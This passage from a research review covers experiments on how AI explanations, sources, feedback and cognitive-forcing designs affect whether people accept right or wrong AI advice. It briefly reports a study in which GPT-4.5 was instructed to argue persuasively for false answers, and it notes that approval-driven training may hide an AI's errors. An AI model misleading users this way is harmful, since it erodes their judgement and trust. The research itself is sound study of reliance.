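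Any lasting loss of skill would be harder to detect, because participants completed the study in about 15 minutes and took the final test only minutes after the AI's support ended. Spitzer and colleagues cite psychological research in which false information kept affecting people's reasoning after attempts to correct it, and suggest that longer exposure to incorrect explanations could entrench misunderstandings. Longer exposure could also give people more chances to notice contradictions between the reasons. In this experiment, each person saw only one kind of explanation, whereas a real AI would produce a mixture of correct and incorrect ones.

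### When users reject the right answer

Two earlier experiments measured how incorrect explanations affect decisions made with the AI, but not what people learned. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify birds. They used a short quiz to divide participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Each person named the species in 12 photographs, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer and an explanation. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about six, and half of the explanations in each set were incorrect.

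Some participants read explanations in words. One of these explanations wrongly described a Cerulean Warbler as having a grey head. Other participants saw three photographs that the AI treated as most similar to the bird in question. In one case, the AI correctly named a Nashville Warbler, but the photographs showed a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart. Morrison and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if it matched the species the AI had named, even when the AI was wrong.

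The mismatched photographs made people reject right advice more often. When non-experts had first given a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 91% of the time if the photographs matched that answer and 65% of the time if they did not (p = 0.01). Experts switched 56% and 40% of the time, a weaker result (p = 0.10). Incorrect descriptions had almost no such effect on non-experts, who switched 86% of the time, compared with 89% for correct ones. Anyone can see that three photographs show three different birds, but finding the error in a description requires some knowledge of birds.

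When the AI was wrong, experts kept a right first answer 57% of the time if the photographs did not match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if they did. Non-experts almost always gave up a right answer in either case. The experts seem to have treated a mismatch as a sign that the advice was wrong, which helped them when it was. But a mismatch did not make wrong advice more likely in this experiment, because the researchers had made incorrect explanations equally common for right and wrong advice. The same suspicion would be useful with an AI whose explanations go wrong mainly when its answers do.

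Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same experiment in *Imperfections of XAI* and reported the effect on accuracy. When explanations were incorrect, non-experts' final accuracy fell from 48.8% to 42.9% with descriptions and from 49.3% to 36.7% with photographs. These figures include birds the AI got wrong, so they do not isolate the effect of bad reasons on right advice. They also come from only 28 non-experts who read descriptions and 25 who saw photographs. Experts did better with the AI than the AI did alone, even when its explanations were incorrect.

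Some explanations stated that a bird was "definitely" a certain species and others that it "might be", but this made no measurable difference to how much people relied on them. Many participants nevertheless said they wanted the tone to reflect the AI's confidence.

In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues focused on right advice with bad reasons. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 master's students in artificial intelligence, along with answers and explanations from a simulated version of ChatGPT. Thirteen of the answers were right, seven with correct explanations and six with misleading ones. In one puzzle, students had to find the word that did not belong with the others. The AI's answer, "flowers", was correct, but its explanation described the remaining words as colours when they were names of flowers.

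Cabitza and colleagues found that students were less accurate when right answers came with misleading explanations rather than correct ones (p < 0.001). A randomly chosen student's score with correct explanations would be higher than a randomly chosen score with misleading ones about 79% of the time. The effect was larger among the weakest students than among the strongest (p = 0.04), but each group contained only about a quarter of the 22 participants.

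The two kinds of explanation came with different puzzles, so the puzzles with misleading explanations may have been harder. Morrison and colleagues reduced this problem by varying which birds each participant saw.

Cabitza and colleagues call their result the "XAI halo effect" (XAI means explainable AI), in which a bad explanation makes users wary of right advice, so they discard it. But they also argue that the students never suspected the explanations, because their confidence in their answers was not significantly lower when the explanations were misleading. These two accounts are hard to reconcile, since a student who trusted the AI and followed its right answer would have solved the puzzle. The confidence result is also weak evidence that nobody was suspicious, because the p-value was 0.086 and a study of 22 people can easily miss a real difference. Some students may have kept their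 own wrong answers simply because the AI's argument didn't persuade them.

### How much error prevents learning

Baer and colleagues varied how wrong the explanations were. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A line's class depended on whether a particular short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the line was full of similar peaks and valleys, so people needed a heat map to see which stretch mattered.

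For one group, the highlighted area covered all of the right stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. Participants predicted the AI's classification of 20 lines and learned the correct answer after each one. They then predicted another 20 without feedback and described the rule they thought the AI was using. The AI always classified correctly, so anyone who learned its rule also learned how to do the task correctly.

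| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so people learned very little once the overlap fell to 70%. The drop from full overlap was 14.6 points (plausible range 7 to 22). The smaller drop at 85% overlap could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a drop of almost 15 points. With full overlap, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the test lines correctly, while nobody scored above 75% at 70% or 55% overlap.

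This is much clearer evidence than the building experiment that incorrect explanations can hinder learning. The difference may be that people could also learn from the correctly labelled photographs, which show what a Georgian building looks like, whereas the right label on a wavy line does not show which of its many peaks matters. If so, false explanations are most likely to hold back people who have no other way to work out the rule.

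Baer and colleagues did not include a group without heat maps, so they cannot tell whether the shifted highlights taught people a false rule or just failed to teach them the true one. The heat maps also stayed on screen during the test, so the results show how well people could predict the AI with its explanations in view, which may differ from how well they could do so without them.

Some participants were themselves right for the wrong reasons. Of the 23 people who did well with fully correct heat maps, nine described the wrong rule and two described none. They may have learned the pattern without being able to describe it, but their scores alone would not have shown that their descriptions were wrong or missing.

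People also did not reliably notice how little they had learned. In the group with 70% overlap, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the group with 55% overlap, although their predictions were close to guesses. Among people who saw fully correct explanations, 59% agreed. To find out whether trainees have learned a task from an AI, an employer would therefore need to test them without it, on cases where a false rule gives the wrong answer.

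## When an explanation helps the user find an error

Most of the explanations described so far either made wrong advice more convincing or left users no better at spotting it. Some explanations do help, and *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that they do so when they make the AI's answer easier to check than to work out.

Their main example is a maze. Suppose an AI answers that there is a route from the entrance to the exit. A user who sees only this answer has to search the maze to check it, which is the whole task. If the AI also marks its route, the user can check whether the line crosses a wall. If it instead lists factor weights, for instance that the gaps near the exit counted strongly towards its answer, the user learns something about the AI but still has to search the maze.

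For many problems, finding a solution is slow but checking a proposed one is quick. It can take a long search to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once. Sometimes a check can confirm that a solution exists but cannot rule one out. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that hits a wall does not prove that it has none.

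Nothing in a loan application shows for certain whether the applicant will repay, so a loan officer can't use a list of weights to check the AI's prediction. At best, the list exposes a bad reason, such as the mark from the portable X-ray machine, but advice given for a bad reason can still be right. Fok and Weld therefore think that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. For example, a user can check a route marked through a maze even if the AI found the exit in some other way. Faithfulness may still help people who are debugging an AI.

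Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the answer. They judged that it did in five, one with mazes and four with question answering. In all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. Most of the other 24 used factor weights. People and AI together did better than either alone in only three of those 24, and in those three they also did so when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking.

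### When checking is worth the effort

Even an easy check takes some effort, and users may skip it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice. A user can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it, and tends to pick whichever seems to offer the most benefit for the effort, usually without consciously calculating it.

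A simple version of the calculation shows how this works. If p is the AI's accuracy and L is the loss from a wrong decision, a check is worth making when

cost of checking < (1 − p)·L

Suppose a wrong answer costs a dollar, and checking always reveals an error, which the user can then easily correct. Checking is worth up to 20 cents of effort if the AI is right 80% of the time, but only 5 cents if it is right 95% of the time. Users therefore have less reason to check a better AI, which may be one cause of the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe. Checking must also take less effort than doing the task alone, or the explanation saves the user no effort.

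Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online participants. Participants solved mazes with four possible exits, helped by a simulated AI that picked the right exit 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its marked route went through a wall. In the first experiment, marked routes reduced over-reliance on large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no difference on small (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25), although the researchers had expected an effect on the medium ones. People could solve a small maze themselves without much trouble, so the route saved them little work.

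The researchers then made some explanations harder to use by replacing the line with written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which people had to transfer to the maze. Over-reliance fell more when an explanation took less effort to check. It also fell when correct answers paid more. In the last experiment, people put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

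This could explain why many earlier explanations had no effect. For example, an AI might estimate the calories in a photographed meal and list the calories in each ingredient. To check the list, a person has to estimate every ingredient, which is about as much work as estimating the meal. But the maze is an unusually favourable case because every wrong answer came with a visibly broken route. An argument for a wrong diagnosis may have no flawed step for the user to find.

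### Heat maps in a factory and in radiology

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested heat maps on two groups of professionals. Workers at a Siemens factory checked 200 pictures of electronic products for missing, wrong or faulty components, making 9,600 judgements in total. In the United States, 113 radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for how likely the product was to be free of faults, or the lung free of lesions. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that the score was based on.

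| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Factory: right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory: wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiology: right predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiology: wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heat maps raised accuracy in both experiments. Senoner and colleagues calculated each person's accuracy separately for faulty and faultless cases and averaged the two, so that the more common kind would not dominate. By this measure, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 96.3% among factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% among radiologists. Both groups with heat maps scored slightly above the AI alone, which reached 95.6% in the factory and 82.2% in radiology.

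The factory workers became better at following correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones. The radiologists overruled fewer wrong predictions, but they improved overall because they followed correct ones more often. With heat maps, they found the same share of lesions as without them (90.4%) and raised fewer false alarms.

The difference probably arose because the factory workers could more easily verify what the heat map highlighted. They also had a picture of a faultless product on screen, so if the heat map highlighted a component, they could compare the two pictures and see whether anything was wrong. A radiologist who looks at a highlighted shadow still has to decide what it is, which is the hard part of the job. The factory workers checked better with heat maps but took about five seconds per picture either way.

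### Logic questions and visual puzzles

A logic question contains all the information needed to check an answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave ten questions from the American law-school admission test to 80 science and engineering students. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 provided the answers, and the researchers chose questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. Four groups of 20 students each saw a different kind of support.

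| What students saw | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT's explanations helped students accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. Few experiments have found both effects. Students who read the explanations scored well above the 60% they would have achieved by always following the AI, but they still missed more than half of its errors.

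No group answered the questions without AI, so the experiment can't show whether these students also did better than they would have alone. The gain in error correction was measured on only four wrong answers from ChatGPT. If its arguments for those four happened to contain obvious flaws, another set of questions might give a worse result.

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They divided 100 students into five groups. The group without AI scored 24.6%. The other four saw answers from an AI that was again right 60% of the time, and they scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. The group that read written explanations followed 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. This was the lowest correction rate of the four groups, though the differences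 in that rate could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw its explanation. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left it almost unchanged at 48.8%, but made them more confident.

Checking a sentence about a visual puzzle may take nearly as much effort as solving the puzzle, because a person has to find the shapes it describes and work out whether the pattern holds; Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar. But the written explanations for the puzzles came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could not reliably count the shapes in some of them. Results on the two tasks may therefore differ partly because one model's explanations were better than the other's.

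### Sources and visible contradictions

Many answers depend on facts that a user can check only by looking them up. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) began *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* by watching 16 people use ChatGPT. One participant asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until they opened a source and noticed the mistake.

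The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional AI called Theta also answered each question and was wrong on half of them. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta.

| What came with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
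|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. When people saw both an explanation and sources, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw only the answer.

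Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65.3% of people who saw only the answer wrote a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% of those who saw an explanation. This is a problem for designs that rely on users to question the AI.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so the sources may not have caused all of this difference. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the links that chatbots provide. Even so, most people who opened one accepted Theta's answer when it was wrong.

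Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it did not (p = 0.002). They agreed with wrong answers that had no explanation about 73% of the time, so a contradiction roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of the explanation.

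The contradictions that Kim and colleagues studied were already in the explanations for three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. The contradictions were also easy to see, since anyone can tell that 213 is about half of 430, yet more than two thirds of people accepted those answers. Wen and colleagues found that training for human approval can make even this clue rarer.

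### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

An expert can check more of an explanation than a layperson can. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Philipp Spitzer, Daniel Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 published cases each. They had almost 14 years of medical experience on average. For each case, the radiologists read a short description, looked at one or two CT or MRI images and typed a diagnosis in their own words.

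One group worked without AI. Each of the other three saw advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in a different format: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
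| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Only the step-by-step reasons gave a significant gain over no AI. Radiologists who read them scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw the short answer (plausible range 0.3 to 14.2), but the difference between these two groups was no longer significant after adjustment for experience and computer skills (p = 0.081). The short answers averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason, so the study compared less explanation with more.

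The advice also differed between the two formats. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when the researchers told it to reason step by step, and 15 when they asked only for a diagnosis. Each case is worth five percentage points of accuracy, so if the two formats were otherwise right on the same cases, the extra correct diagnosis could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the better advice. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists with step-by-step reasons still did better than those with short answers (p = 0.016). But the step-by-step reasons had no significant effect in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with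 the short answer. The researchers note that this comparison excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference.

They conclude that the reasons helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors. The evidence for this is weak. Radiologists followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasons, and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time when it came with a short answer, depending on whether the brief explanation was correct. The reasons seem to have helped mainly with correct advice, which radiologists followed more than 90% of the time.

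The list did much worse when the advice was wrong. When the first diagnosis listed was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63.3% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80.0% of the time if the explanation was incorrect. A list of five diagnoses may look complete and discourage doctors from considering a sixth. GPT-4 alone scored higher than every group of radiologists, including those who read its step-by-step reasons.

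### Learning from feedback about a bad adviser

Users who can't check a particular answer may still learn over time how far to trust an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them, one at a time, with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

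The third experiment used random assignment to isolate the effect of feedback. In the first four conversations, the adviser was either always right or always wrong. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the correct answer that the participant had been most confident in. The table shows how often the 203 students who held conversations gave up that answer.

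| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback learned to doubt the bad adviser. Students who received none relied on both advisers to a similar degree (the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). They became no warier of the bad adviser even though their conversations with it contained four false arguments in a row.

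Feedback was harmful when the adviser had been right before. After seeing it proved right four times, two thirds of the students gave up a right answer when the adviser argued against it. They had learned how often the adviser was right, but this did not help them judge its next argument. Feedback had a similar effect on other students in the experiment, who saw only a one-line hint with no argument. They gave up the right answer 25% of the time if earlier hints had been right and 6% of the time if those hints had been wrong.

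People sometimes accepted the adviser's answers even after feedback had shown them that earlier ones were wrong. In the first experiment, the adviser gave four wrong answers in a row, and participants saw a correction after each. They still accepted the adviser's answer to the final question, which they felt unsure about, 61% of the time.

Feedback also did not teach people why the adviser was wrong. In the same experiment, participants rated two possible reasons on a scale from 1 to 7. For the adviser that had been wrong four times, they gave honest mistakes an average of 5.7 and deliberate instructions to mislead, the true reason, an average of 5.9. The distinction matters because someone who suspects honest mistakes might reasonably keep using the AI for easier questions, while someone who suspects deception should stop.

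Jones and colleagues found that trust was high from the start and that feedback about errors lowered it. They had expected people to start out cautious and gain trust as the adviser proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, which compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers, participants sided with GPT-5 in 83% of first disagreements and with the humans in 50%.

What people already knew gave them some protection against being misled. Jones and colleagues combined the first and final conversations from all four experiments, in which the adviser's record gave no indication of whether it was now right. They estimate that a language model would talk people out of a right answer 82% of the time if they had been 50% confident in it, and 60% of the time if they had been 90% confident. Confidence made less difference when the first answer was wrong. The model would talk people out of it 83%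 of the time at 50% confidence and 77% of the time at 90%.

The experiment was harsher than ordinary use, because few AI systems are always wrong or have instructions to defend false answers. But the feedback was better than most users get, because it was immediate and left no doubt about the right answer.

### What a useful check requires

Designers have the most influence over an explanation's content. A chatbot that advises a tenant about a rental contract can quote the clause it relies on, so the tenant can look it up. A bank's AI can cite two missed payments, which a loan officer can also look up. But the officer can't check whether those payments mean this applicant will default, so the officer can verify only part of the advice.

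The user also needs to know enough to make the check. The tenant may find the clause but not know that the law overrides it. In the dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, wrong predictions reduced laypeople's accuracy more than physicians', although the physicians' accuracy was low to begin with. A factory worker needs less expertise than a doctor because the worker can compare the product with the picture of a faultless one.

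Feedback can make up for some missing knowledge if it arrives soon and is about the advice itself. Loan officers may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and they never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Doctors often don't hear what happened to patients who went elsewhere. Even prompt feedback mainly shows how reliable the AI is on average, so users still need a way to check individual answers, particularly when the AI has a good record.

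Users must also have time to check. Heat maps did not slow the factory workers down, but when Theta was wrong, people with sources and no explanation spent about half a minute longer on each question than people who saw only the answer. Half a minute is not long for one decision about a rental contract, but it adds 50 minutes to the day of a radiologist with a hundred scans to read. According to the cost-benefit account, many users will skip a check that takes that much time.

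## Making the user think before accepting

An explanation can't expose an error if the user doesn't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident how often users leave explanations unread. They analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants gave their own answer, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI was correct for 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw factor weights, shown as highlighted data, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

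In the second round of data collection, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told participants to choose the wrong answer. It was meant as an attention check, and 87% of participants failed it. Across the study, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases.

The result from the hidden instruction probably overstates the problem. The instruction came with the easiest case, the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, and some people may have read the instruction but refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. People took about twice as long over the final decision when the AI disagreed with them, so they seem to have checked more carefully when they had a reason to. Quick final answers were also right more often, at 75.1% for those that took under two seconds and 66.8% for those that took over 20, perhaps because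 people spent longer on the harder cases.

Designers who want users to think have to do more than hold their attention, because reading for longer did not make participants much better at judging the AI's advice. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. They spent longest on the text explanations, which also persuaded them most. Participants who read the text and had no experience with AI switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong.

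### Delaying the advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick, automatic judgement so that a person has to reason about the decision. The idea came to AI from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the example of a "diagnostic time-out", in which a doctor pauses to consider another diagnosis before settling on one. Evidence for cognitive forcing in medicine was already mixed. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* tested such a tool without AI. Doctors who thought aloud in interviews seemed to reason better with it, but the randomized comparison did not confirm a benefit.

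Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

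The researchers tried three ways of forcing people to think. One design asked for an initial answer before showing the advice, a second made people wait 30 seconds for the advice, and a third showed it only when they clicked a button. Results did not differ significantly among the three, so the table combines them and compares them with ordinary designs that showed the advice and explanation immediately.

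| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Copied the AI's ingredient, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But people with forcing still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI, and forcing barely changed accuracy over all the meals. Lower accuracy on the meals where the AI was right must have offset the gain. The averages imply that people found the right ingredient on those meals about 72% of the time when they saw the advice immediately and about 67% with forcing.

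Forcing gained 19 points when the AI's advice was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right, so it would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. This threshold is rough, because the loss was calculated from rounded averages and could be due to chance, but it suggests that forcing is more useful with a mediocre AI than with an excellent one.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether forcing helps some people more than others. They divided participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait, and from 3% to 6% among people low in it. The second increase could easily be chance. They warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. On the simpler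 measure of finding the right ingredient, however, the groups gained almost equally, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, and people low in need for cognition benefited least. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments in which people looked for the shortest path through a network (264 people) or corrected spelling and grammar (210 people). The AI suggested a solution with a full explanation, a partial one that left some thinking to the user, or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance, but full explanations reduced it more. In tasks like these, a full explanation makes errors easy to check, so a partial one leaves out some of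 the information the user needs to find them.

Answering first can also make people stubborn. In the student experiment, Spillner and colleagues found that the longer people took over their first answer, the less likely they were to switch when the AI disagreed. This protects them from wrong advice but could make them reject correct advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier studies of radiologists, which found that experts who answered first made less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

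### Turning the explanation into a question

Another approach is to have the user finish the AI's reasoning. The doctor might read "If the white cell count is this high, how likely is bronchitis?" instead of "This is pneumonia because the white cell count is high". The question points to the relevant fact but leaves the doctor to draw the conclusion.

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues had people judge whether statements were logically valid. People spotted flawed logic better when the AI asked questions than when it explained its verdict. The AI was always right, however, so the experiment doesn't show that questions protect people from a mistaken AI. An AI that wrongly suspects bronchitis could ask, "What usually causes a week-long cough in a healthy adult?" A doctor who reasons from that question to the wrong answer might hold it more firmly than one who was told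 it.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six forms of decision support, including questions that prompted users to reflect on the AI's suggestion. In the study, 108 people each made 20 decisions about meals for someone with diabetes. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and finally saw it again with one form of support. The other forms were explanations in text or images, the AI's confidence, a request for the user's own confidence, and a chart of past performance.

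Accuracy improved significantly with the AI's confidence levels (p = 0.004), but not with the questions (p = 0.302). The researchers think the questions demanded too much effort, which is possible, but each design had only 18 participants, so a useful effect could have gone unnoticed. A significant result for one design but not another also doesn't show that the first works better.

The AI was right in 77.5% of these decisions. Among people whose first answer was wrong, 42% corrected it after correct advice. Among those whose first answer was right, 54% kept it after wrong advice. These figures pool all six designs, so they show the room for improvement but not whether the questions helped people resist wrong advice.

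### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which gives users no recommendation to simply accept. The AI may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the user chooses which to investigate and asks for the evidence for and against each. A doctor could select "pneumonia" and see that the cloudy lung supports it and the lack of chest pain counts against it, then do the same for "bronchitis". Miller hopes users will rely on the evidence instead of a verdict.

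Le and colleagues, a team that includes Miller, built such a system with a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a fact x,

weight of evidence = log [ P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false) ]

Suppose 60% of patients with pneumonia have a high white cell count, compared with 20% of similar patients without pneumonia. The ratio is 3, and its logarithm, the weight, is positive, so a high count supports pneumonia. A fact that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero, and one that is rarer in pneumonia has a negative weight. The system can add up the weights to compare hypotheses if the facts are independent. Fever and a high white cell count often occur together, so adding both would partly count the same infection twice.

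The researchers asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The AI's prediction was right for six houses and wrong for the other six. One group saw the prediction and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence about all three price levels, also without the prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
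|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Gave a different answer when the AI was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the likelihood people gave and what turned out to be true, so it penalizes confident mistakes most. People who could compare all three prices had significantly better scores than either of the other groups, and all three groups took about 18 minutes. Hiding the prediction helped much less when people saw evidence about only one price, and many found that evidence hard to interpret.

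People who saw all the evidence gave the AI's wrong answer 20.6 percentage points less often than the group that saw the prediction, but they also gave a different answer 6.6 points more often when the AI was right. That trade-off is worthwhile with an AI that is wrong half the time, but the advantage would disappear once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time, even if every avoided error had become a right answer. The real threshold is probably lower, since people who avoided the AI's wrong price could still choose the other wrong one.

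Evidence can mislead even without a recommendation. For one house, the evidence pointed clearly to a medium price when the true price was high, and all the participants chose medium. In a follow-up with 95 people who explained their answers, some noticed when the evidence for two prices was about equally strong, and they became less certain. The display therefore helps most when the AI's evidence is visibly mixed and least when it points clearly to the wrong answer.

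*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age, education and part-time work. Participants in the evaluative AI group could click one button for evidence in favour and another for evidence against.

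| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 51.7 |

Evaluative AI had the worst average score, close to the 0.25 that a person would get by answering "50%" every time. The differences in score could be due to chance (p = 0.154), partly because each person made only four estimates. The evaluative AI group took significantly longer than the group given only a recommendation, and about 63% of them opened the evidence in every round. When participants later described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the individuals, compared with 1.6 for those with evaluative AI. The evidence may have replaced some of their own thinking instead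 of prompting more of it.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results. Le and colleagues showed some evidence automatically, while Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it and had far more facts to consider. The AI's accuracy may also matter, because users lose more by not seeing its recommendation when the AI is more accurate. Kornowicz's AI would have been right about 15 of the 20 people in the pool, or 75%, which is close to the point where the trade-off in the house-price experiment stops being favourable.

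### An argument against the AI's own advice

An AI could also keep its recommendation and add the strongest argument against it. The doctor would read "bronchitis", followed by "The high white cell count and the cloudy lung suggest pneumonia instead." The doctor then sees evidence that the recommendation alone would leave out, and doesn't have to think of the alternative unaided.

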